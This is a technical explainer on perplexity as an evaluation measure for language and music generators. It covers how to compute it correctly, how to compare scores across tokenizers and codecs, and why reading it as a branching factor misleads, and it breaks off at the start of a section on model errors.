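# Perplexity as a measure of generative sequence models: how to compute it, how to read it as a branching factor, and where it fails for music and other creative output

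## What perplexity is and the three ways it is used

Perplexity measures how well a probability model predicts a sequence, such as a sentence, a melody or a sound recording. The more probability the model gives to what actually comes next at each step, the lower its perplexity. The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that puts all its probability on the right continuation every time. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50 options has a perplexity of 50. The measure dates from speech recognition research in 1977 and is now standard for language models, which write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Many music generators work the same way, so researchers can compute their perplexity too.

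### Tokens

The pieces are called tokens, and they come from a fixed vocabulary. In text, a token is usually a word or part of a word. A common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. *Does Notation Matter?* (2026) describes it as repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of tokens into a new entry until the vocabulary reaches a target size. "The" would then be a single token, while "perplexity" might be split into "per", "plex" and "ity".

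There are more ways to turn written music into tokens. *BEAT* (2026) sorts them into three families: streams of events in MIDI (the standard format for exchanging notes between keyboards and computers), grids of pitch against time, and printed scores turned into text. The piano vocabulary in *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) belongs to the event family. One of its 1,499 tokens starts pitch 60, which is middle C, in the right hand. Another moves time forward by 120 ticks, which is a sixteenth note because a quarter note lasts 480 ticks.

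Recorded sound has no ready-made units, and a waveform holds tens of thousands of numbers per second. Most token-based audio generators therefore use a codec, a neural network that compresses sound, with some loss, into discrete codes. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) explains this using MusicGen, an open music generator from 2023. MusicGen's codec splits audio of 32,000 samples per second into frames of 640 samples, or 50 frames per second. It describes each frame with four tokens from tables of 2,048 entries. The first token gives a rough version of the frame and the other three correct it. A 30-second clip therefore takes 6,000 tokens. The song generator described in *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also runs at 50 frames per second but needs only one token per frame, from a table of 65,536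 entries.

One second of music is 200 tokens in one system, 50 in another, and perhaps only a handful of note events in a third. Because perplexity is an average per token, this difference affects any comparison of their scores.

### From single steps to whole sequences

A next-token model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words, in which the model follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Mikey Shulman, chief executive of the song-generator company Suno, said in *Making Transformers Sing*, an early 2024 Latent Space interview, that his company's approach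 is likewise to predict the next tiny bit of audio and keep doing that for as long as the song should last.

The same step-by-step probabilities also give a probability for a complete sequence, because the chain rule lets them multiply:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". A music generator usually also has a text prompt or lyrics, which are part of the context at every step. MusicGen predicts up to four tokens at once, one from each of its four streams, but the product still includes every token.

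This calculation is not possible for every generator. Diffusion models, the other large family in music, start from noise and refine a whole excerpt over many steps, and Modrzejewski and colleagues note that the likelihoods of these models are not available in closed form. Even for a token-based system, the calculation may cover only part of the generation process. In Feng and colleagues' system, a next-token model writes the token sequence and a separately trained renderer turns it into sound, so perplexity over the tokens does not measure the renderer's quality.

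### Surprisal, entropy, cross-entropy, perplexity

Products of thousands of probabilities are awkward to handle, and logarithms turn them into sums. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

surprisal of xₜ = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token to which the model assigned probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and one with probability 1 carries none.

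Surprisal belongs to one event that has happened. Entropy is the average surprisal to expect from a distribution before anything has happened, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

*N-grams*, an older draft chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, borrows an example about a race with eight horses. The entropy is 3 bits if all eight are equally likely to win, and 2 bits if their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four. It is lower in the second case because most of the probability is on a few horses.

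Cross-entropy covers the case where one distribution p supplies the outcomes and another distribution q does the predicting:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Suppose the uneven probabilities are the true ones, but a forecaster treats all eight horses as equally likely to win. Every winner then takes 3 bits to encode, so the cross-entropy is 3 bits, while the entropy is 2. The extra bit comes from using the wrong probabilities and is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can be zero but never negative, so no model's cross-entropy can be lower than the entropy of the source. Human composers are not fully predictable, so even an ideal model would have a perplexity above 1 on new pieces, and nobody knows exactly what the lowest possible value is.

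The true distribution of human music or text is unknown, so in practice the average surprisal over a long sample serves as an estimate of the cross-entropy. The theorem that justifies this estimate assumes a source whose statistics do not change over time. *N-grams* notes that natural language does not meet this assumption and treats the result as an approximation. Music presumably does not meet it either, since a piece can change key or tempo halfway through.

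Perplexity is the exponential of that average surprisal:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ) = ( 1 / p(x₁, …, xₙ) )^(1/n)

Jurafsky and Martin give the right-hand form, which is the nth root of one over the probability of the whole sequence. The root adjusts for length. Without it, a long piece would look worse than a short one merely because its probability is a product of more factors below 1.

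For example, suppose a model gave the actual notes of a four-token melody the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 2.079 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.386 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.386 |

The average surprisal is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. The other form gives the same result, because the whole melody has probability 1/256 and the fourth root of 256 is 4.

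The last column repeats the sum with natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. Changing the base multiplies every surprisal by the same constant, and raising the new base to the new average undoes the change, so e^1.386 is again 4. Any base works as long as the logarithm and the exponential share it. Mixing bases is an easy mistake because machine-learning software usually reports losses in nats. Here, 2^1.386 would give a plausible but wrong perplexity of about 2.6.

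Because the average is over logarithms, a single very low probability raises the perplexity a lot. If the model had given the third note a probability of 1/1024 instead of 1/8, the average would have risen to 3.75 bits and the perplexity from 4 to about 13.5, with the other three predictions unchanged.

### What training does to the number

A next-token model learns by lowering its perplexity on the training data. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the loss at each position in a training sequence is the negative log probability of the token that actually came next, and that training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. That average is the exponent in the formula for perplexity, so lowering it also lowers perplexity on the same data. Modrzejewski and colleagues give the same objective for music models that predict codec tokens. A model can partly memorise its training sequences,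 so an evaluation needs sequences that were not in its training data.

Training and scoring also both add the true next token to the context after each prediction, whatever the model predicted. Generation adds the model's own output instead. A music model could therefore predict each next moment of a human recording well but lose coherence after generating a minute of its own music, and scoring on human data would not test for this.

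A model with only this next-token training is a base model. Most chat assistants, and a growing number of music generators, then go through preference tuning, which trains the model to produce outputs that people prefer. Feng and colleagues took about 500 prompts, made four versions of each with different captions and lyrics, and generated four candidate tracks per version. Music experts ranked the candidates, and the team kept the two furthest apart in the ranking from each group of four, which left about 2,000 pairs. Their method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the preferred track relative to the rejected one, measured against the model before tuning. This objective does not reward better prediction of human recordings, so from this stage on the developer is no longer optimising what perplexity measures.

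### Three numbers with similar names

The original use is held-out perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts human work. The model under test assigns probabilities to sequences that were made by people and that it was not trained on. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split the logarithm of this perplexity into the entropy of the human data plus the model's divergence from that data. If the test set and tokenization are fixed, the entropy is the same for every model, so any difference in score comes from the divergence.

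In generative perplexity, the model under test produces the sequences, and a separate model, the scorer, assigns their probabilities. For text, the scorer is typically GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. *Beyond Masks* (2026) uses the same formula for ordinary and generative perplexity, changing only the source of the data and the model that scores it. Generative perplexity became popular because of text diffusion models. Their own probabilities are hard to compute, as are those of music diffusion models, but their samples are easy to run through a scorer. The result measures how predictable the output is to that particular scorer. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) treats predictability as a sign of fluency, though a generator can also lower the score just by producing less varied output.

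The output branching factor needs neither human data nor a scorer. At each step of generation, one takes the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, then averages over the steps and exponentiates. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) defines it this way and interprets it as the effective number of plausible next steps. The paper distinguishes it from ordinary perplexity, which measures how well a model fits a reference dataset rather than how broad the model's own output is. In its experiments with Llama language models, the versions with instruction and preference tuning usually had a branching factor two to five times smaller than the base models, and at the very start of an answer tuning could reduce it from about 12 to 1.2.

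A single step shows how the output branching factor differs from held-out perplexity. Suppose a model gives four possible notes the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits, equivalent to about 3.4 equally likely notes, and the step contributes this amount to the output branching factor whichever note the program then draws. If the model is instead scoring a human melody, the step contributes 3 bits to held-out perplexity if the composer wrote one of the two least likely notes, and 1 bit if the composer wrote the most likely one.

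| Quantity | Who made the sequences | Which model gives the probabilities | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity | People | The model under test | How well does the model predict human work? |
| Generative perplexity | The model under test | A separate scorer | How predictable is the output to the scorer? |
| Output branching factor | The model under test | The model under test | How many options does the model keep open as it generates? |

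The three measures can give very different results for the same generator. For example, a generator that plays middle C forever and gives every other note probability zero has an output branching factor of 1. Its held-out perplexity is infinite if the test set contains any other note. Its generative perplexity could be very low, since after a few bars almost any scoring model will assign high probability to another middle C.

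None of these formulas includes listeners' judgments. Held-out perplexity may still tell us something about quality, because a model that predicts human music well must have learned many of the regularities people put into it. But the record of automatic measures in music is discouraging. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that the field's default, the Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real ones, correlates only weakly with what people prefer. Shulman told Latent Space that benchmarks are far worse in audio than in text and that the only good judge is "your ears". Listening tests are slow and expensive, though, while computing perplexity takes very little extra computation once the model is running. Anyone choosing between two music generators, or two versions of one, will want to know which of these three numbers, if any, predicts whether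 people will like the output.

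## Computing perplexity and making two scores comparable

Held-out perplexity takes the most care to compute, and the other two measures reuse many of its steps. Most mistakes produce a plausible number that is too high or too low, without causing an error message.

### Test data that was not in training

The first step is to set aside whole pieces for testing and exclude them from training. For music, this split has to come before cutting pieces into windows or making transposed copies. Otherwise one chorus of a song can end up in the training set and the next in the test set, and the perplexity will be too low.

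Wang (2026), in *How Far Should Tokenization Go?*, compared ways of encoding pop piano arrangements and kept each source song in one part of the split: 1,378 songs for training, 184 for choosing between versions of a model, and 185 for the final test. Wang also looked for duplicates, including transposed copies and pieces with the same rhythm and intervals, and found none that crossed the split. Wang did not evaluate models on the test songs until the final models were fixed. Picking the best of many versions by test score makes the winning score overstate how well that model performs.

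*Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023) trained models on a large collection of MIDI files, which it split by a simpler rule based on the first digit of each file's hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents). Anyone can reproduce this split. But two people's transcriptions of the same pop song have unrelated hashes, so one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

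If someone else trained the model, the next step is to search its training data for the test pieces. For text, a common method is to look for shared runs of 13 words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) flagged every test item that shared such a run with the training corpus, then rescored the models without those items. The result can depend on the length of the run. In *HRM-Text* (2026), the larger of two models showed a statistically significant sign of contamination on a reading benchmark when the check used runs of 13 tokens, but not when it used runs of 20. For melodies, it makes sense to compare intervals instead of absolute pitches so that transposed copies also match. If the developer does not publish the training data, about the only safe choice is to test on music released after the data was collected.

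Training on even one copy of the test set can lower a model's perplexity on it, and more copies can lower it much further. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text, to which they added between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test set of 5,000 competition maths problems. From the uncontaminated models, they estimated that the lowest test loss achievable on clean data, even with unlimited computing power, was 3.594 nats per token, a perplexity of about 36. Almost all the models trained with a single copy of the test set had a lower loss than this. With 316 copies, the estimated minimum fell to 0.0347 nats, a perplexity of 1.04.

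The share of problems the models solved hardly changed until there were about 100 copies, and rewording the problems erased the gains. So the models had memorised the test, which could be detected in the loss with far fewer copies than in the answers. The floor is extrapolated from fairly small models with one training run per setting, so I would not rely on its exact value.

### Tokens, windows and stride

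The next step is to run the model's own tokenizer over the test set and record the number of tokens. The test set's length in bytes, seconds or notes is also worth recording, because comparing models requires it.

Most pieces are longer than a model's context. In *Anticipatory Music Transformer*, the context is 1,024 tokens, about 16.5 seconds of music at the test set's average rate, while an average piece has about 12,000 tokens. The quick solution is to cut each piece into a dozen separate windows, but the model then starts each window without the key, tempo or theme in its context, so its first predictions there are poor.

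Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, call this the "early token curse". The alternative is a sliding window. After each pass the window moves forward by a fixed number of tokens, the stride, and only the new tokens at its end count towards the score. The older tokens in the window serve as context. Press and colleagues trained one language model for each of several window lengths and scored each model both ways on the same Wikipedia text:

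| Window length in tokens | Perplexity, separate windows | Perplexity, sliding by one token |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35.37 | 24.98 |
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |

The 3,072-token model scores better than the 1,024-token model by 0.46 with separate windows, but by only 0.05 with a sliding window. Most of the apparent advantage came from having fewer window starts in the test set, and little from better use of long contexts.

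Sliding the window one token at a time cut the speed of the longest model from 14,700 tokens per second to 5. A stride of 512 gave that model the same perplexity at 2,500 tokens per second. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) recommends a stride of a quarter of the window, which leaves every token after the first window with at least three quarters of the full context. It also warns against cutting off long samples, which biases comparisons between models with different context lengths.

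A window of 1,000 tokens can cover five seconds in one audio model and twenty in another. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) therefore fixes the duration of its windows and calculates the token count for each speech model. The same approach suits music when the aim is to give two models equal context. A comparison meant to find the better complete system should instead give each model the longest context it supports. Both approaches are reasonable, but a report has to state which one it used.

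### Starts, ends and a single division

A model needs some context to predict the first token, usually a special start token. The model never predicts the start token, so it should not count towards the sequence length. *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1999) follows the usual convention of counting the end-of-sentence token, which the model does predict, but not the start token. Counting the start token makes a large difference on short sequences. The four-note melody from the previous section had 8 bits of surprisal and a perplexity of 4. If the start token counted as a fifth token with no surprisal, the average would drop from 2 bits to 1.6 and the perplexity to about 3.

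Scoring should exclude padding, the dummy tokens that programs often add to short sequences so that they can process several at once. These tokens are trivial to predict, so including them lowers the score. Scoring should also use the model's full probabilities, without the settings used for generation. Many generators discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, and if a human composer chose a discarded token, the perplexity would be infinite.

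What remains is to add up the surprisal of every token in every piece, divide once by the total number of tokens, and exponentiate. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which documents a widely used evaluation program, gives the formula in this form:

perplexity = exp( −Σⱼ Σᵢ ln p(xⱼ,ᵢ | xⱼ,₁, …, xⱼ,ᵢ₋₁) / Σⱼ Nⱼ )

Here j runs over the pieces, i over the tokens in a piece, and Nⱼ is the number of tokens in piece j.

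Perplexity over several files should be computed from their total bits divided by their total tokens. If one file has 1,000 tokens at 2 bits each (perplexity 4) and another has 100 tokens at 6 bits each (perplexity 64), the total is 2,600 bits over 1,100 tokens, or 2.36 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of about 5.1. Averaging the two perplexities wrongly gives 34. Averaging the two files' losses before exponentiating gives 16, which is also wrong because it gives the short file as much weight as the long one.

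### Converting to a common unit

A perplexity computed this way is an average per token. If a tokenizer cuts the same piece into more tokens, the perplexity is usually lower because the same total surprisal is spread over more tokens. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the tokenizer breaks text into single bytes because its script was missing from the language model's training data. This raises the token count, so the perplexity per token can look respectable even though the model has not learned the language.

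The remedy is to divide the total surprisal by something that belongs to the piece and not to the tokenizer. For text this is usually the number of bytes:

bits per byte = log₂(perplexity) × tokens / bytes

A model with a perplexity of 12 whose tokens average 4 bytes needs 3.58 bits per token, or 0.90 bits per byte. A model with a perplexity of 18 whose tokens average 5 bytes needs 4.17 bits per token but only 0.83 bits per byte, so it predicts the text better despite its higher perplexity.

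Music has no natural byte, but it has seconds:

bits per second = log₂(perplexity) × tokens / seconds

A model with a perplexity of 3 at 10 tokens per second needs 15.8 bits per second. A model with a perplexity of 1.6 at 25 tokens per second needs 17.0 bits per second, so it is again the worse predictor despite its lower perplexity.

*Anticipatory Music Transformer* used this conversion to compare two encodings of the same 561 hours of test music. The first represents each note as an arrival time, a duration, and a pitch with its instrument. The second represents the start and end of each note as separate events, with the waiting times between them. The first produced 125 million tokens and the second 115 million. Small models trained for the same number of steps scored 80.4 bits per second with the first encoding and 85.9 with the second, so the encoding with more tokens gave better predictions.

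The same paper also reports a perplexity of 14.9 per note for the first of these models. Since a note takes three tokens, this is the cube of the perplexity per token, which is about 2.46. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who missed the units could easily take them for the scores of two very different models.

Wang divided by the number of notes and rests instead, which made it possible to test whether byte-pair encoding helps a music model. The encoding shortened the sequences by 56.8 percent, from 3.56 tokens per note or rest to 1.54, but the model then needed 0.81 more bits for each note or rest. Making musical time explicit in the encoding lowered the bits per note or rest from 7.12 to 6.27. Wang's models had under a million parameters, so larger ones might not show the same pattern. But sequence length alone is a poor guide to how well a model will predict.

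On a fixed test set, models rank the same whether their scores are per second, per note or per byte, because the divisor is the same for every model. The choice does matter when comparing scores across test sets. A fast étude has more notes per second than a slow hymn and will usually take more bits per second, even for a model that handles both equally well. Text has the same problem across languages, since some scripts need more bytes for the same content. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports bits per sentence on translations of the same text, which it describes as arguably fairer.

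### Is bits per byte really independent of the tokenizer?

Bits per byte can depend on the tokenizer, though many papers call it "tokenizer-agnostic". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested this with models that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models would all score the same if the measure were neutral, but their scores differed. On English web text, the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte, about as much as the total score of either model in the text example above.

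Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from data and gives common strings their own tokens, so even uniform guessing over that vocabulary gives common text a higher probability than rare text. The tokenizer already contains some statistics of the language, even when the network has learned none.

A measure should ideally give the best expected score only to the true distribution, give the same score to systems that agree on the probability of every text, and give untrained models equal scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can do all three unless the untrained models happen to make identical predictions. Bits per byte does the first two but not the third.

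An alternative called unigram-normalized loss subtracts the loss of a simple model, based only on how often each token occurs, from the loss of the model being evaluated. Earlier work supported it by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation came almost entirely from mixing small and large models. After they removed the effect of model size, the correlation was 0.057, and different vocabularies scored best on the two measures.

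The head start matters little to someone choosing a complete system, because the tokenizer is part of what they are choosing. Bits per byte still shows correctly which system encodes the text in fewer bits, but it can't separate the network's contribution from the tokenizer's.

### Where conversion fails

The conversion also assumes that the score covers the whole probability of a piece, but it usually covers slightly less. A tokenizer may normally split a word into two tokens, while the model also gives some probability to spelling it with three or four. If the usual split has a probability of 0.010 and the others add up to 0.001, the true surprisal of the word is 6.51 bits. The standard calculation counts only the usual split and gives 6.64 bits, so the reported figure is an upper limit on the true surprisal.

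Chords raise the same issue in music. The three notes of a triad can be listed in six orders that all sound the same. Wang's encoding always lists simultaneous notes from low to high, so the model can learn the rule. If the order were random, it would add about 2.6 bits per triad to the model's loss.

A more serious problem arises when one encoding leaves information out. Oore, Simon and colleagues (2018), in *This Time with Feeling*, trained recurrent neural networks on about 1,400 performances from a piano competition, recorded on a piano with sensors. Their vocabulary had 413 events: 128 for pressing a key, 128 for releasing one, 125 for moving time forward and 32 for how hard the pianist struck the keys, which MIDI calls velocity. They reported the average log-loss per event on held-out performances:

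| Version | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| Baseline, trained on 15-second clips | 0.765 |
| Baseline without velocity | 0.619 |
| Notes lengthened to include the sustain pedal | 0.663 |
| More transposed and stretched copies in training | 0.755 |
| Fewer such copies | 0.784 |
| Trained on 30-second clips | 0.750 |

The version without velocity scored best. Oore and colleagues point out that its task is easier, since it never has to predict how loud a note will be. It also cannot produce the dynamics that the project set out to capture. Dividing by seconds would not make the comparison fair, because this version would still not be predicting loudness. The pedal version is not a fair comparison either, because it changes when notes end and makes many of them end together. Only the baseline and the last three rows in the table predict the same kind of events, and their scores lie between 0.750 and 0.784.

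A partial fix is to compare the two models only on the events both predict. This means adding up each model's surprisal on key and timing events, leaving out the baseline's velocity events, and dividing each total by the duration in seconds. The baseline might still have an advantage because its context includes earlier velocities.

Conversely, an encoding can move information out of the sequence and store it separately, and the score should then include those separate bits. Wang shifted every song to a common pitch reference, which saved 0.125 bits per note or rest. Restoring the original pitch requires knowing which of 12 possible shifts was used, and storing that takes 4 bits. When Wang added those 4 bits to every eight-bar window, the saving fell to 0.091 bits per note or rest.

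Diffusion models usually provide only a bound on the probability of a sequence, as Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) explain in *Generative Frontiers*. The gap between the bound and the true value is unknown and varies with the model's design, so when two diffusion models are built differently, the one with the worse bound may still be the better predictor.

### Codec tokens and parallel codebooks

The missing-information problem is most severe with lossy codecs. MusicGen uses 200 tokens per second with 2,048 options for each, so a model that guesses uniformly needs 11 bits per token, or 2,200 bits per second. Feng and colleagues' system uses 50 tokens per second with 65,536 options for each, so the same guessing needs 16 bits per token, or 800 bits per second. The second score is almost three times lower, even though neither model has learned anything about music.

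Different audio codecs discard different parts of the sound, and a model's perplexity doesn't account for what its codec discarded. If a codec turned every recording into the same token, a model could reach a perfect perplexity of 1. Changing the unit can't correct for this, so perplexity can compare audio models only if they use the same codec with the same settings.

Even with one codec, the reported number depends on how the loss combines its parallel tables, or codebooks. The usual method is to average over both time frames and codebooks:

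loss = −(1 / TK) Σₜ Σₖ log p(cₜ,ₖ | context)

T is the number of frames, K is the number of codebooks, and cₜ,ₖ is the code from table k in frame t. Suppose a model with four codebooks has an average surprisal of 5 bits on the first and 8, 9 and 10 bits on the others. The mean is 8 bits per token, a perplexity of 256. The sum is 32 bits per frame, a perplexity of about 4.3 billion. At 50 frames per second, both correspond to 1,600 bits per second.

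The average gives MusicGen's rough first codebook the same weight as each of the three that correct it, so three quarters of the terms concern fine detail. A model that got better at the corrections but worse at the rough version, which presumably carries most of the tune, could still improve its overall score. Reporting a separate score for each codebook would show this.

Some models predict all the codes of a frame at once, so they cannot use one code to help predict another. Their summed surprisal is still valid, though it may be higher than that of a model that predicts the codes in turn. Other models stagger the codebooks in time, which leaves filler positions at the start and end that the average should skip. If training gives some codebooks extra weight, the training loss is no longer an average surprisal, and evaluation requires an unweighted loss.

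### Putting a confidence interval on a difference

If two models have scores in the same unit on the same test set and one is slightly better, the difference may depend on which pieces are in the test set. A bootstrap estimates how much by drawing many new test sets at random from the existing pieces, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the difference for each.

Resampling to get a confidence interval should draw whole pieces, not single tokens. Tokens from one piece share a key, a style and often a repeated theme, so they are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports a similar effect in a study of AI-generated research ideas, where resampling whole groups of related comparisons instead of single ones widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27 percent.

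Here is a small example with four pieces:

| Piece | Seconds | Model A, bits | Model B, bits | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,500 | 1,450 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 3,400 | 3,200 | 200 |
| 3 | 60 | 1,080 | 1,110 | −30 |
| 4 | 140 | 2,020 | 1,990 | 30 |
| Total | 500 | 8,000 | 7,750 | 250 |

Model A scores 16.0 bits per second and model B scores 15.5, so B is better by 0.5. One random draw might be pieces 1, 3, 3 and 4. The differences add up to 20 bits over 360 seconds, so B's advantage shrinks to 0.06. Another draw might be pieces 1, 2, 2 and 4, where the differences add up to 480 bits over 640 seconds and B's advantage grows to 0.75. Each draw uses the same pieces for both models, so a piece that is hard for both does not distort the comparison.

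With four pieces there are only 256 possible draws. Sorting their results and cutting off 2.5 percent at each end gives a 95 percent interval from −0.14 to 0.86. B did better on three of the four pieces and in total, but the interval includes zero, so the test set is too small to settle which model is better.

A real test set has too many possible draws to list, so a program takes a random sample of them. *GatedV* (2026), which tests a change to the design of language models, uses 2,000 draws. For each draw, it adds up the losses and token counts of the chosen documents, then divides the total loss by the total token count, as in the original calculation.

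This interval accounts only for the choice of test pieces. Training the same model again from a different random start also changes its score, and resampling the test set does not measure that change. Press and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.24 for their baseline's perplexity of 18.65, almost five times the gap of 0.05 between their two long-context models under the sliding window. *GatedV* therefore trains several pairs of models from different random starts and averages each document's loss difference over the pairs before resampling. Wang trained three copies of every version and reported whether each result held in all three. Byte-pair encoding worsened the score in all three copies. Splitting pitch into note name and octave saved only 0.03 bits per note or rest, with two copies improving and the third staying roughly level.

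## Reading perplexity as an average number of continuations

People often explain a perplexity of 20 as a choice among 20 equally likely continuations at each step. This is exactly right if every step has 20 equally likely options and the model assigns each a probability of 1/20. Otherwise, the 20 is an average over steps that may have very different numbers of likely continuations, and in held-out perplexity it also includes the model's prediction errors.

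### Counting the leaves of a tree

If a model gives each of k options a probability of 1/k, the surprisal is log k whichever option comes next, so the perplexity is exp(log k) = k.

For whole sequences, it helps to picture every possible output as a path down a tree that branches at each token. A tree with B branches at every step and N steps has B^N leaves, one for each complete sequence. Real trees are uneven, so Yang and colleagues replace the real tree with a balanced one that has the same total entropy H:

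effective number of sequences = exp(H)

B = (effective number of sequences)^(1/N) = exp(H / N)

Suppose the first token has 2 equally likely options and the second has 8. The options multiply to give 16 possible sequences, so the branching factor B is the square root of 16, which is 4. B is therefore the geometric mean of 2 and 8 rather than their ordinary average, 5.

Even a small B can allow a lot of variety. A branching factor of 1.2 over 100 tokens corresponds to 1.2^100, or about 83 million, equally likely outputs.

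### What the count was for

Speech researchers introduced perplexity because they needed a count like this. A recogniser has to work out which word someone said, and this gets harder when more words could come next. Jelinek, Mercer and colleagues (1977), in *Perplexity—a Measure of the Difficulty of Speech Recognition Tasks*, used counterexamples to show that vocabulary size is an inadequate measure of this difficulty. So are branching factors, which average the number of words a grammar allows next. They proposed perplexity instead and reported it for three well-known tasks:

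| Task | Vocabulary size | Dynamic branching factor | Perplexity per word | Perplexity per phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 | 2.14 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 | 1.69 |
| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 | 1.52 |

CMU-AIX05 has the largest vocabulary of the three and the lowest perplexity. Its perplexity is slightly below IBM-Raleigh's, even though its branching factor is almost five times as large. In IBM-Lasers, the branching factor equals the vocabulary size, but the perplexity is only about 21.

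A plain count of possible next words is misleading because rare words count as much as common ones. If one word has a probability of 0.9 and 999 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the count is 1,000, but the entropy is 1.47 bits and the perplexity is about 2.8.

The last column divides the same uncertainty over phones, which are single speech sounds. For IBM-Lasers, the word and phone perplexities are consistent if a word has about four phones, since 2.14⁴ is about 21. Perplexity can therefore be read as a number of options only when the unit, such as a word or a phone, is specified.

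Some grammars specify which sentences are allowed but not how often people use them. Jelinek and colleagues showed that perplexity still applies, because every finite-state grammar has a set of probabilities that maximizes its entropy. If a grammar allows M sentences of N words each, entropy is highest when the sentences are equally likely, and the perplexity is then the Nth root of M.

Even for speech, perplexity does not measure how easily the options are confused. An equal choice among the spoken names of the letters B, D and P has a perplexity of 3, and so does an equal choice among three long, unrelated words, although the letter names are much easier to confuse.

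### The average can hide very different steps

If half the steps in a sequence have only one option and the other half have 16 equally likely options, the perplexity is the square root of 1 × 16, which is 4, even though no step has four options.

Yang and colleagues give a similar example with two trees of two-token sequences. In one tree, each token is a choice between two options. In the other, the first token has four options and determines the second. Both trees have four leaves and a branching factor of 2. In music, the first tree could represent a generator that makes small choices throughout, and the second a generator that picks one of a few tunes at the start and plays it without variation.

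Real text is uneven in this way too. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the entropy of a language model's next-token predictions across positions in web text. With more context, a growing share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, while the rest kept a broad spread of uncertainty. A histogram of the entropy at each step would show this, and it takes little extra computation once the model has produced its probabilities.

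Perplexity also doesn't give the chance of a correct guess. If two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the perplexity is 1.38 and its reciprocal is 0.72, but always picking the likelier option is right 90 percent of the time. The gap can be much larger with real models. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a perplexity of 12.5 per token on held-out text for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J's top guess was right 58 percent of the time, whereas a guess among 12.5 equally likely options would be right 8 percent of the time. A model about fifty times smaller had a perplexity of 29.3 and still guessed 48 percent of the tokens correctly.

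The same gap appears in an older example. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on 583 million words. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English printed in 1961, and got a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character. People often quote this result as a perplexity of 247 per word, though that number is probably wrong. "The" makes up 7.1 percent of English words in the frequency counts that Shannon used in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). So someone who always guessed "the", ignoring the context, would be right about 7 percent of the time, not once in 247 tries (0.4 percent).

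Brown and colleagues never report the 247, however. It corresponds to 7.95 bits per word, which is what 1.75 bits per character gives for words of about 4.5 characters. Shannon's average English word has 4.5 letters, but that excludes the space after it, and the trigram model had to predict spaces and punctuation as well. The corpus has 5.96 million characters and 1,014,312 tokens, or 5.9 characters per token, which gives about 10.3 bits per token and a perplexity of roughly 1,250. The perplexity is still about 700 if one counts only the bits for choosing the word and leaves out spelling, capitals and spacing, so the correction strengthens the point about "the".

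### The model's mistakes also count as options

So far the probabilities have mostly been the true ones. But a model can also waste probability on options that never occur.

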